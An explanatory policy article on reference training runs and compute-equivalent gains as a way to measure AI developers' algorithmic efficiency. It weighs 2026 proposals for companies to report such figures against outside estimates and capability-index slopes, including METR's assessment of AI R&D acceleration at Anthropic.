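# Reference training runs as a reported measure of a developer's algorithmic efficiency

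## What a reference training run measures

A reference training run is a training run that an AI developer repeats at intervals on a fixed task, using its current methods each time, to measure how much computation the task takes. AI models improve partly because developers use more computation to train them, and partly because developers learn to get more out of the computation they have. Outsiders can track the growth in computation reasonably well because it requires chips and data centres. Improvements in methods happen inside the company, and a reference run is one way to measure them. Hernandez and Brown (2020) made an early measurement of this kind at OpenAI in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They counted the computation that later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. By 2019, the best of them needed 44 times less than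 AlexNet had.

### Compute, recipes and scaling curves

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses a rule of thumb for language models: training compute is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 20 billion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens therefore takes roughly 1e24 FLOP, a 1 followed by 24 zeros.

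The recipe is everything the developer chooses in training apart from the hardware and the amount of compute. It includes the architecture (the layout of the network), the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters), the data and the training schedule. Researchers often call all of this the "algorithm". A post in the opinion newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, uses "software" instead, on the grounds that much of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data.

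A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. Its loss is the average penalty for giving a low probability to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss is better. A loss of 2.4 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 9%. Loss never reaches zero because text is partly unpredictable, and researchers call the lowest possible loss on a dataset its irreducible loss.

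If a developer trains models with the same recipe but different amounts of compute, the results trace a scaling curve, which relates training compute to performance for that recipe. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) fitted such a curve to small Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. In the fitted curve, loss approaches a floor of 1.9, and the gap above that floor shrinks in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.093. Doubling the compute closes about 6% of the remaining gap, and halving the gap takes around 1,700 times as much compute. Small differences in loss can therefore correspond to large differences in compute.

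### From two runs to a gain

A better recipe reaches a given capability level with less training compute, so its scaling curve sits further left on a chart of capability against compute. The compute-equivalent gain measures this shift as the compute the old recipe needs to reach a given level, divided by the compute the new recipe needs.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) introduced the measure in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* for a somewhat different purpose. They wanted to compare enhancements that developers add after the main training run, and asked how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. They look for a smaller model with the enhancement that outperforms a larger model without it. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's is then a lower bound on the gain. Gundlach and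 colleagues generalize this ratio to a function of the compute budget. For every budget C, the gain f(C) is the number such that the new recipe with C/f(C) matches the old recipe with C. A single reported gain is one point on that function. The gain is undefined if the old recipe levels off below the target, because no amount of compute would let it reach the target.

Suppose a developer's recipe needs 1e24 FLOP to reach a target score, and eighteen months later its current recipe reaches the same score with 2.5e23 FLOP. The required compute has fallen by a factor of 4, or about 2.5 per year (4 to the power 12/18). *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes stating such results as a yearly percentage reduction in compute, which here is about 60%. The example's rate of one halving every nine months is close to the rate Ho and colleagues estimate for language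 models between 2012 and 2023, a halving about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a stated baseline recipe. If the same developer now trains a large model with 1e25 FLOP, the run counts as 4e25 FLOP of effective compute, because the recipe of eighteen months ago would have needed four times the compute to produce an equally good model. In its post on the Hernandez and Brown paper, OpenAI compared this adjustment to correcting dollars for inflation. Effective compute depends on the baseline recipe, just as inflation-adjusted dollars depend on the base year. Measured against the developer's current recipe, the same run counts as only 1e25 FLOP.

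The 4e25 figure is right only if a gain measured at around 1e24 FLOP still holds at 1e25. Hernandez and Brown extrapolated much further. They multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by the 25-fold gain they had measured at AlexNet's level of accuracy over that period, to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They called that part of their paper more speculative than the rest, and it was, because AlexNet is tiny compared with the models to which they applied the gain.

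### What the developer may change

In a fixed-model test, the developer retrains a specified model and reports the compute it took to match the original's performance. The developer may change the optimiser, data and schedule, but not the architecture or size. Each token therefore takes nearly the same number of FLOP to process as before, so the reported compute can fall only if the model learns as much from fewer tokens.

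The AlexNet results give an idea of how much a reference run misses when its network is fixed. EfficientNet, the network behind the 44-fold figure, needed 22 times fewer passes over the training images than AlexNet and half as many FLOP per pass. Hernandez and Brown attribute the gains between 2012 and 2019 mainly to sparser connections, batch normalisation (a step that rescales signals inside the network), shortcut connections between layers, automated search for better architectures, and a better choice of network size. All of these change the network, so a developer that had spent those seven years retraining AlexNet would have measured almost none of the resulting gains. It would still have measured some improvement, since Hernandez and Brown's measured efficiency often rose by a factor of 2 to 4 when they smoothed the schedule for shrinking the training updates and left the networks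 unchanged.

In a fixed-capability test, the developer can train any model it likes until the model reaches a set score or loss. This lets the developer change the architecture, the size, and the balance between parameters and data. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Ho and colleagues calculate that correcting this cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 2 to 4 at the scale of the frontier models of the time. A fixed-model test could not have measured this gain.

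Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues also show the difference between the two designs. They swapped single components of a small Transformer and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The table groups their results by the test that would detect them. The figure for data is their interpretation of other researchers' work, and they consider it highly uncertain.

| Change of recipe | Compute-equivalent gain | Fixed-model test | Fixed-capability test |
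|---|---|---|---|
| Newer optimiser | 1.67 | Yes | Yes |
| Newer learning-rate schedule | Under 1.05 | Yes | Yes |
| Better training data | Up to 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Newer activation function (the non-linear step in each layer) | 1.17 | No | Yes |
| Newer encoding of word order | 1.44 | No | Yes |
| Newer placement of normalisation | 1.87 | No | Yes |
| Whole change from the older LSTM architecture to a modern Transformer | 7.9 | No | Yes |

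These gains do not multiply. Multiplying the separate results gives a predicted gain of 21.7 for the whole change from LSTM to modern Transformer, but the measured gain was 7.9. So a developer cannot get a reliable total by multiplying the gains from its individual improvements. It has to train with all of them at once. A fixed-capability test does this for the whole current recipe, and a fixed-model test does it for everything except the architecture and size.

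The result of a fixed-capability test also depends on whether the target is a loss or a benchmark score. Loss is precise, but it is comparable only between models that predict the same text, split into tokens the same way. It also misses most of the gains from post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more useful without making it better at predicting text. A benchmark score reflects post-training but has the usual problems of benchmarks, such as models that do better on the test than elsewhere. Neither target shows whether the best attainable performance is improving. In an example from Chan and colleagues, the compute needed to score 50% on a benchmark falls every year while the best attainable score stays at 75%, so the developer would report steady gains throughout.

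### Fixing the compute instead

The developer can instead fix the compute budget, train the best model it can and report the performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares public models both ways, by the compute that successive models needed for the same capability and by the capability they reached on the same budget. A fixed budget is easier in practice because the developer knows in advance how much compute it will use. With a fixed target, it has to guess how large a model to train, and may have to try several sizes before one reaches the target without overshooting.

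A performance figure at fixed compute is not yet a gain, and the scaling curve turns it into one. The developer takes the new recipe's result and reads off the old recipe's curve how much compute the old recipe would have needed to get there. Dividing by the fixed budget gives the compute-equivalent gain. If the loss follows a curve of the kind described above, with floor E and exponent α, the formula is

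gain = ((old loss − E) / (new loss − E))^(1/α)

Suppose the old and new recipes get the same budget and reach losses of 2.40 and 2.34. With a floor of 1.9, their gaps above the floor are 0.50 and 0.44. The ratio of these gaps is 1.136, and raising it to the power 1/0.093 gives just under 4. The fourfold gain from the earlier example therefore appears here as a 0.06 difference in loss.

The accuracy of the conversion depends on the scaling curve. Gundlach and colleagues found an exponent of 0.093, but they note that an earlier study, with different data and a different tokenizer, found 0.154. With an exponent of 0.154 and the same floor, the same two losses give a gain of 2.3. A developer that reports performance at fixed compute would also have to report its old scaling curve for others to check the gain.

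The same conversion works with benchmark scores. The post in Epoch AI's newsletter compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open model released in 2025, with GPT-3, from 2020. The two used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Given how MMLU scores rise with compute among OpenAI's other models, the difference implies a gain in algorithmic efficiency of 2 to 5 times a year.

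### Why count FLOP

A reference training run is measured in FLOP because its cost in dollars also depends on hardware prices. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) separates hardware price performance (FLOP per dollar) from algorithmic efficiency (performance per FLOP), and a cost in dollars combines the two. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, used dollars in January 2025 when he explained that an innovation that acts as a "compute multiplier" of 2 gets a company 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. He added that new generations of hardware have the same effect. If the price of a FLOP had halved over the eighteen months of the worked example, the cost of reaching the target would have fallen by a factor of 8, but the recipe would account for only a factor of 4. Chip-hours have the same defect, because a faster chip does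 more FLOP in an hour.

Measuring in compute and measuring in dollars can give very different results. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to reach the accuracy of ResNet-50, another image classifier, fell by a factor of 10. Entrants in a public contest called DawnBench cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of 184, from $2,323 to $12.60. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the fall in compute took about four years and the fall in cost took less than one. Still, most of a 184-fold drop within a year must have come from cheaper cloud computing and from people learning to use their chips more fully.

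Counting FLOP misses some software improvements, because they leave the FLOP count unchanged. Gundlach and colleagues mention FlashAttention, which organises memory on the chip so that training runs faster with the same arithmetic. Hernandez and Brown say that their own figures leave out gains from lower-precision arithmetic and better use of the chips. A reference run measured in FLOP therefore understates what a developer's engineers have achieved, but the figure does not change when Nvidia releases a new chip.

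### What decides whether the figure is useful

Outsiders can't tell from a reported gain of 4 alone whether it holds at other scales. Small reference runs use less compute, but the models that people worry about are large. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* point out that one test would be enough if a gain were the same at every scale, but that a scale-dependent improvement, whose gain varies with the amount of compute, needs tests at many scales. Two developers who both report 4 may also have started from different baselines, aimed at different targets or left different things out of the compute they counted. Each developer runs its own test and decides how much effort goes into tuning each run, and perhaps which target to use. If a high or low number has consequences, the developer may therefore be able to steer the result towards the number it wants.

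## The case for asking developers to report the figure

Supporters of reporting point out that only the companies can directly observe improvements in their training recipes. A company that trains models year-round could measure the improvement at little extra cost. OpenAI argued for public measurement of this kind in 2020. Three research groups revived the idea in 2026, mainly because AI systems now do part of the work of improving AI, and governments have few ways to tell whether this is speeding up progress.

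### OpenAI's measurements and its public tracker

Hernandez and Brown compared the compute needed to train networks to AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. A network matched AlexNet if its five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the images. For the later networks, they relied mostly on open-source re-implementations. AlexNet had used 3.1 teraflop/s-days, the work a machine doing a trillion operations per second completes in 3.1 days (about 2.7e17 FLOP). EfficientNet used 0.069 teraflop/s-days in 2019. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months (VentureBeat, 2020).

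OpenAI compared this with Moore's law, the observation that the density of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Over seven years, Moore's law gives an 11-fold improvement, while better networks gave a 44-fold improvement. The compute needed for other tasks, which OpenAI tracked over shorter periods, fell even faster. The first two halving times in the table come from OpenAI, and the other three are calculated from the adjacent columns.

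| Task | Period | Fall in training compute | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling images as well as AlexNet | 7 years | 44 times | 16 months |
| Labelling images as well as ResNet-50 | 4 years | 10 times | 17 months |
| Translating English into French as well as a 2014 system | 3 years | 61 times | 6 months |
| Playing Go as well as AlphaGo Zero | 1 year | 8 times | 4 months |
| Playing the video game Dota 2 as well as OpenAI Five | 3 months | 5 times | About 1 month |

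The spread was too wide to support a single rate of algorithmic progress, and OpenAI said it would take systematic measurement to find out whether an algorithmic version of Moore's law exists. It attributed some of the pattern to the fact that the first system with a new capability usually needs a great deal of compute, while refined versions need much less. If that is right, a company that measures against a target it first reached last quarter will probably report faster gains than one with a five-year-old target.

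The Dota 2 result is the closest in the table to a developer's own reference run. Three months after OpenAI built a system that beat the world champions, it surpassed that system with a fifth of the training compute. But OpenAI made this comparison once, not on a regular schedule. For the other rows, Hernandez and Brown studied systems that other groups had built.

Because of these results, OpenAI began publicly tracking efficiency records, starting with ImageNet and a standard translation test. It invited researchers to submit better results in return for credit. ImageNet entrants could not use outside data, while translation entrants could train on whatever they liked. OpenAI reasoned that models that do well on little compute are good candidates for scaling up, and that a good account of AI progress must include both hardware and algorithmic gains because they multiply. It also expected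 the trend to give policymakers a better sense of what a capability will cost in a few years. If the compute needed halves every 16 months, a training run that only a large company can afford today will need an eighth as much compute in four years, and any fall in chip prices would reduce its cost further.

The tracker did not become the running record that OpenAI intended. In April 2024, four years after the launch, its newest entry was still EfficientNet, from May 2019. The tracker depended on volunteers and could cover only models whose recipes were public.

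The tracker also contains an error that is useful to anyone designing a reporting scheme. For accuracy at ResNet-50's level, OpenAI lists 17 teraflop/s-days for the original network and 0.75 for EfficientNet. That is a factor of 23, but OpenAI states a factor of 10. The 17-month halving time fits the factor of 10, so the error is probably in one of the compute figures. Readers can notice it only because OpenAI printed the compute next to the ratio.

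### What the 2026 proposals ask for

OpenAI's tracker collected published results, while the newer proposals ask companies for internal ones. Chan and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation GovAI, include compute efficiency among fourteen metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. They measure it as the yearly percentage reduction in compute, using capability tests that include tests of AI research skill. Ideally, a company would report it separately for training and for inference (running the finished model).

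Each company could publish its own figure, or the metric could be published only as an industry average. An average reveals less, since readers can't tell which company is ahead. But it also makes it harder to see one company speeding up, which the metric is meant to detect. If six companies were improving at the same pace and one doubled its pace, the average would rise by only a sixth.

Chan and colleagues rate the metric's feasibility as moderate to high. A company could get an incomplete but informative figure from its existing training runs and test results. A more accurate figure might require training extra models that it would never deploy, and they suggest keeping that cost down by concentrating on post-training. OpenAI was more optimistic in 2020, calling such figures straightforward to work out because they are a slice of the learning curves that every experiment produces. This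 argument is most convincing when a company happens to train a model of about the right size for the target. A frontier model passes an old target early in its training, but a smaller model would have reached it with less compute.

The researchers who proposed this metric rate its commercial sensitivity as low to moderate. They expect leading companies to report it gladly, to attract customers and staff, and lagging companies to hesitate. A voluntary scheme would therefore tend to collect figures from the companies with the best ones. Other metrics on their list are harder to obtain and more sensitive. For example, they rate a survey of how far AI takes part in high-stakes decisions as low to moderate in feasibility and high in sensitivity. Even so, they include that survey among the metrics they tell companies and governments to start with, and leave out compute efficiency. They reserve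 those recommendations for metrics that others have neglected, which may explain the omission, since they cite seven earlier studies of compute efficiency. Still, they don't treat reporting it as urgent.

They also acknowledge its weaknesses. Models may reach the top of a benchmark, after which it can't measure further gains, and results shift with the details of the test set-up. It doesn't show the best attainable performance, as in the example above of a benchmark where the top score stays at 75%. It also doesn't show whether a gain came from better algorithms, better data or more compute. Compute can be the cause because some improvements work better at larger scale.

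The idea has support from a wider group. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. They list fourteen indicators of progress in automating AI research and mark only three as both especially feasible to collect now and especially valuable: measurements of AI research progress, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, and the impressions of researchers inside the companies. Their example of the first is the compute needed to reach a fixed training loss, which is what a fixed-capability test measures. They say some companies "have begun to measure" it, but do not name the companies or give their results.

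That remark strengthens the case because it suggests that part of the work is already under way and that the missing step is disclosure. Toner and colleagues explain that companies might not take that step on their own because they have little incentive to spend resources on collecting such information, some of it is commercially sensitive, and they may prefer to share what supports a story that attracts investors.

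The most detailed request comes from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. IFP responded in August by asking companies to publish how quickly their models are improving and to break down the causes in units of effective compute. The breakdown would cover pre-training (the first stage of learning from text), post-training, algorithmic improvements, data, distillation (training a model on the outputs of another) and scaffolding (software around a model that helps it use tools or work through long tasks). IFP also wants companies to publish how they divide their compute among these activities and commercial use.

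A breakdown by cause would require more than Chan and colleagues' single percentage, and it would be harder to do well. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments showed that gains from separate improvements don't multiply, so a company cannot measure each cause alone and present the results as shares of a total. The categories also overlap, because distillation happens during training and a better algorithm may be an algorithm for post-training. Two companies could therefore correctly split the same total in different ways. A total from one run of the whole current recipe has neither problem, and the breakdown is most useful as an addition to it.

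In response to the objection about trade secrets, IFP argues that most leading companies in the US and China already understand the general technical trends, so publishing them would change little between competitors. For information about a particular company's automation of research, it argues that the public interest outweighs commercial sensitivity. It would make an exception for some details of new breakthroughs. The argument is more persuasive for a total gain than for a breakdown of its sources. Rivals can learn from a reported gain of 4 that an improvement exists, but if they also learn that most of it came from post-training, they know where to look.

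IFP recommends voluntary publication and presents this as a return to earlier habits. OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture, training and data in detail in 2020, and in 2022 Google published how training compute, data and architecture relate to capability. IFP says companies now disclose most of the information on its list in a limited way or not at all.

### Separating better recipes from more compute

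A finished model's test score doesn't show whether an improvement came from more compute or from a better training recipe. The difference matters for forecasting because outsiders can estimate how far chips, electricity and money will let compute grow, but the limits on recipe improvements are not visible in the same way. Better recipes also lower the cost of training for everyone who learns of them.

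Anthropic ran into the difficulty when it tried to put a number on past progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) sets out the conditions under which the company will tighten its safeguards, and one condition required an estimate of how fast the effective compute of the most capable models had grown between 2018 and 2024. The company arrived at about 35 times a year by multiplying three factors:

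- growth in training compute, 4.2 times a year
- better algorithms, 2.8 times a year
- improvements in post-training, 3 times a year

The first two numbers come from public estimates by Epoch AI and its collaborators. Anthropic describes the third as an informal estimate.

The total is sensitive to that guess. If post-training had contributed a factor of 2, effective compute would have grown by about 24 times a year, and if it had contributed 5, by about 59. Anthropic then squared the yearly figure to define its threshold, which widens the range to roughly 550 to 3,500. So to write a safety threshold in terms of effective compute, Anthropic had to rely on outside estimates and one rough guess for what its competitors and the industry as a whole had achieved.

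Reference runs could replace much of this guesswork for later years. A fixed-capability test with a benchmark score as its target would measure the combined gains from algorithms, data and post-training, and the company already knows how much compute it used. The test would not separate algorithms from data, but for forecasting, that matters less than separating the recipe as a whole from compute.

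### Noticing an acceleration

The 2026 proposals are motivated by the worry that AI systems will do more and more of AI research, and that progress will speed up inside the companies before anyone outside notices. Participants at a workshop held by Toner and colleagues broadly agreed that extreme versions of this are possible but disagreed widely about how likely they are. Companies often use new models internally before releasing them, which further delays outsiders in noticing. Chan and colleagues expect large, sustained gains in compute efficiency to be one sign if automation does speed up the discovery of better algorithms and data.

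Public evidence does not yet show whether this has started. IFP points out that Anthropic's benchmarking puts its recent Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Both depend on models that a company has finished training, but a company could run a reference test every quarter, whether or not it had a new model to release.

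A change in the pace of algorithmic progress would be easy to see if the measurement were accurate. If the compute needed to reach a target halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated for language models up to 2023, it falls by a factor of 1.3 in a quarter and 2.8 in a year. If the pace doubles, the factors become 1.7 and 8. A single quarter's result might not stand out from ordinary variation between runs, but three or four in a row would. The percentages that Chan and colleagues propose make the change look smaller than it is, because a 2.8-fold fall is a reduction of about 65% and an 8-fold fall is a reduction of about 88%. A halving time would show the change more clearly, because it would drop from eight months to four.

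This kind of comparison needs earlier results, which is a reason to start before any acceleration. A company that starts late could reconstruct its past rate of progress only if it had kept its old training recipes in working order.

The compute figure can't show why a company is improving its recipe faster. AI systems may be doing more of the research, or the company may have hired more researchers or given them more compute for experiments. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading their metrics together, and the compute figure would need to be combined with company data on staff and experiments. Toner and colleagues warn that signs from inside companies may lag behind the changes they reflect, and that new data may not resolve the disagreement among experts, because the two camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

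### Thresholds written in effective compute

A figure for algorithmic efficiency matters more when a company has promised to act at a certain value. In the 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic tied three decisions to effective compute. It would fully test a new model that had at least 4 times the effective compute of the last one it had fully tested. It would pause training if a model matched or passed the capabilities of one that needed stricter security than the company had in place, and it counted equal or greater effective compute as a match. It also set its highest threshold for automated AI research at a "dramatic acceleration", which it defined as two years of average 2018–2024 progress within one year. Progress compounds, so at 35 times a year, two years of progress is a factor of 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000.

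A reference run suits only the threshold for acceleration, which concerns a rate over a year. The other two thresholds require Anthropic to place a particular model on its scaling curve, in one case while the model is still in training. Anthropic planned to do that with a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science, but it called the measurement an open research question. It had no measure for improvements after pre-training, so it used elapsed time instead, and six months of accumulated improvements would also trigger a full test.

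Anthropic has reworded its threshold for acceleration several times. In October 2024 it had a single threshold for AI research, which a model could cross either by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company or by causing "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". The company split this into two thresholds in March 2025. When it rewrote the policy in February 2026, it described acceleration as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic (2026) explains that readers could have taken this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April the company specified that it meant progress in aggregate AI capabilities.

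The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July keeps that meaning. Dramatic acceleration now requires aggregate capabilities to progress at twice both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. A footnote still uses effective scaling as an example of doubling. If compute normally grows 3 times a year and algorithmic efficiency also improves 3 times, effective compute grows 9 times, and doubling that rate of progress would mean something like 81 times.

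In that example, if compute still grew only 3 times, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve 27 times in the year for combined growth to reach 81 times. That is as much as it usually improves in three years. A reference run would give an outsider who already had a good estimate of the company's compute the one other number needed to judge whether the company was near that point. The company's own threshold does not depend on that number alone, though, because Anthropic now defines it by capabilities and also has to judge the cause.

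Forecasters have used an even more demanding definition. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting the answers to general questions, about a threefold acceleration. This meant that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Anthropic estimates that effective compute grew 35-fold a year over roughly those six years, so it would have to grow about 43,000-fold a year to meet the definition.

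METR measured a newer model's effective compute against the older model's recipe, assuming a team had about three months to adapt that recipe to the larger scale. Without that adjustment, a recipe tuned for small runs might do badly on large ones, which would make the gain look larger than it is. To decide when two very different models perform equally, METR imagined a panel of experts judging their economic value, because no single benchmark can compare models so far apart. A reference run is simpler because it holds the target fixed, but for the same reason it could not settle METR's question without further evidence from larger models.

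The experts gave the threefold acceleration a median chance of 20%, and the superforecasters gave it 8%. Asked to assume that AI systems could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts gave a median of 20.5% and the superforecasters 18%. The sample is tiny, some participants seem to have understood the definition differently, and METR calls the results only suggestive. Both groups thought a large acceleration in physical compute was unlikely and that post-training was the component most likely to speed up. A figure meant to warn of acceleration therefore needs a target that responds to post-training, so loss is unsuitable.

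## The case for relying on other evidence

A sceptic can agree that governments should know how fast AI companies are improving their training methods and still see little use for reference training runs. Outsiders already estimate the rate from released models, and at least one company already reports how fast its models' scores are rising. A reference run takes compute and staff time, and it measures how efficiently a company can repeat something it has already done. Publishing the result might also help the company's competitors.

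### Estimates from released models

To estimate algorithmic progress from outside, researchers need to know each model's training compute, capability and release date. One method is to pick a capability level, find the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and measure how fast the minimum compute falls. Another is to fit one statistical model to all the data that predicts capability from compute and release date.

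Ho and colleagues estimated the rate of algorithmic progress statistically, using 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from the known relation between a model's loss, its number of parameters and its amount of training data. They assumed that better recipes make each parameter and each token worth more every year, at constant rates, and found the rates that best fitted the measured losses. Compute is proportional to parameters times data, so the two growth rates add up to a rate for compute. By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every eight months, an efficiency gain of roughly 3 times a year. They chose among about 90 versions of the statistical model by checking how well each predicted the losses of models left out of the fit. Their estimate covers pre-training only.

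*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates progress from 2023 to 2025, including post-training. It was written by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The researcher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and tracked the least compute needed to reach each of a series of scores. The median rate across those scores was a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. After taking earlier studies into account, the researcher expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

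One critic objected that the result relied on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which many people believe needed so much compute because of inefficient recipes. If an inefficient model is the first to reach a score, the next model to get there looks like a breakthrough. For example, Grok 3 was the first model to reach 45 points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less compute, although nobody had improved recipes by that much in a week. The fitted rate of improvement at that level was about 30,000-fold a year.

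But removing both models left the median at 16 and lowered the weighted average only from 57 to 44, and the critic withdrew the claim that the two models drove the estimate. The critic still thought the estimate was too high, partly because developers tune newer models more closely to benchmarks. Although the critic and the researcher had begun by disagreeing about whether the method worked at all, they made similar forecasts of how much the compute needed for one score would fall over the next year. The critic's central figure was about 13 times and the researcher's was 20.

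In February 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the published estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Its best guess was a factor of about 10 each year, counting post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Researchers using different methods and different sets of models had all found that the compute needed falls by a factor of several each year. A sceptic can fairly say that this is enough for governments to know that today's frontier capabilities will soon be much cheaper, without any company running a test.

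### The slope of a capability index

Companies can also measure acceleration without training anything extra. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on dozens of benchmarks into one score. The best scores have risen along a fairly straight line since 2024, so faster progress would make the line steeper. Anthropic calculates its own version and reports the slope in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models.

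The first large change came with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic fitted one line to its models up to a chosen break point and another to later models. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.86 times. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.28 times. The higher figure depends on a single model released two months after Opus 4.6, so it is weak evidence of a lasting rate.

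The next card showed that the trend was unsettled. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only 1 point above the old line, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 could not lower the measured slope, however, because Anthropic calculates it only from models that set a new high.

Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives four possible explanations for the jump: it was a fluke, Anthropic used an unusually large amount of compute on one model, AI systems are learning general skills that help on every long task, or they are already making Anthropic's researchers much faster. Todd thought the first two most likely, and noted that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger model. Outside analysts converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch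 AI's scale to include OpenAI's and Google's models, and found Mythos Preview roughly on trend.

Anthropic was also cautious in its later system cards. At the start of September, the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026) described the model's effect on the company's own AI research as in line with current trends. Three weeks later, the *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) reported that Anthropic's internal measures did not show a sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. The card for Haiku 5.5 then reported a 1.7-fold speed-up from all causes.

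In November, METR published a much more thorough study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewing employees and examining data on training compute, staff numbers, AI use and the scores of unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's index alone, the speed-up was 1.9 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), this was higher than the figure in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR included newer, unreleased models.

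The table compares the published figures. The last two rows come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), which summarizes METR's report.

| Measurement | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview card, break at Opus 4.5 | 1.86 |
| Mythos Preview card, break at Opus 4.6 | 4.28 |
| Haiku 5.5 card | 1.7 |
| METR, Anthropic's models including unreleased ones | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
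| METR, same index with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that about 80% of the speed-up came from the use of AI, but stressed how uncertain that was. It gave almost no weight to staff polls in which employees put their own productivity at up to 12 times normal. It also warned that the index may exaggerate progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the baseline period.

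This example strongly supports sceptics of reference training runs. Outside reviewers used the company's existing records to measure an acceleration and rule out the most obvious explanation for it. If governments can get reviewers that kind of access, repeating a training run seems less direct and less informative.

The same example shows that good access does not end disputes about what the slope means. In a companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Days after METR's assessment, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and again judged that its model had not crossed the acceleration threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*,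 argued that the company could not be confident of this given METR's estimate. The estimate included a newer internal model than the released one, though he considered the two reasonably close. A measured speed-up of 1.9, with an interval that starts at 1.5, does not settle whether a company has reached 2.

### Old targets and trade secrets

Even an accurate reference run may measure the wrong kind of progress. MIRI distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed for a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the increase, due to better recipes, in the best capability anyone can reach. A fixed-capability test measures catch-up progress, which can be fast even when there is little frontier progress.

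Distillation is the clearest way a company could report a large efficiency gain without improving its best model, because a smaller model can come close to an existing strong one with much less compute. But Epoch AI points out that if a company has only trained models up to 1e25 FLOP, distillation won't give it a more capable model for the same 1e25. The slope of a capability index avoids this problem because it follows the best models directly.

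I think the objection holds for a target the company passed long ago but is much weaker for a run with a fixed compute budget, where a higher score is a new best for that budget.

The rate of catch-up also matters because it affects how soon smaller companies, or groups with worse intentions, can afford what only the leaders can do today. But outside estimates are about as useful as reported reference runs for predicting this, since those groups won't have the leading company's training recipe unless it leaks.

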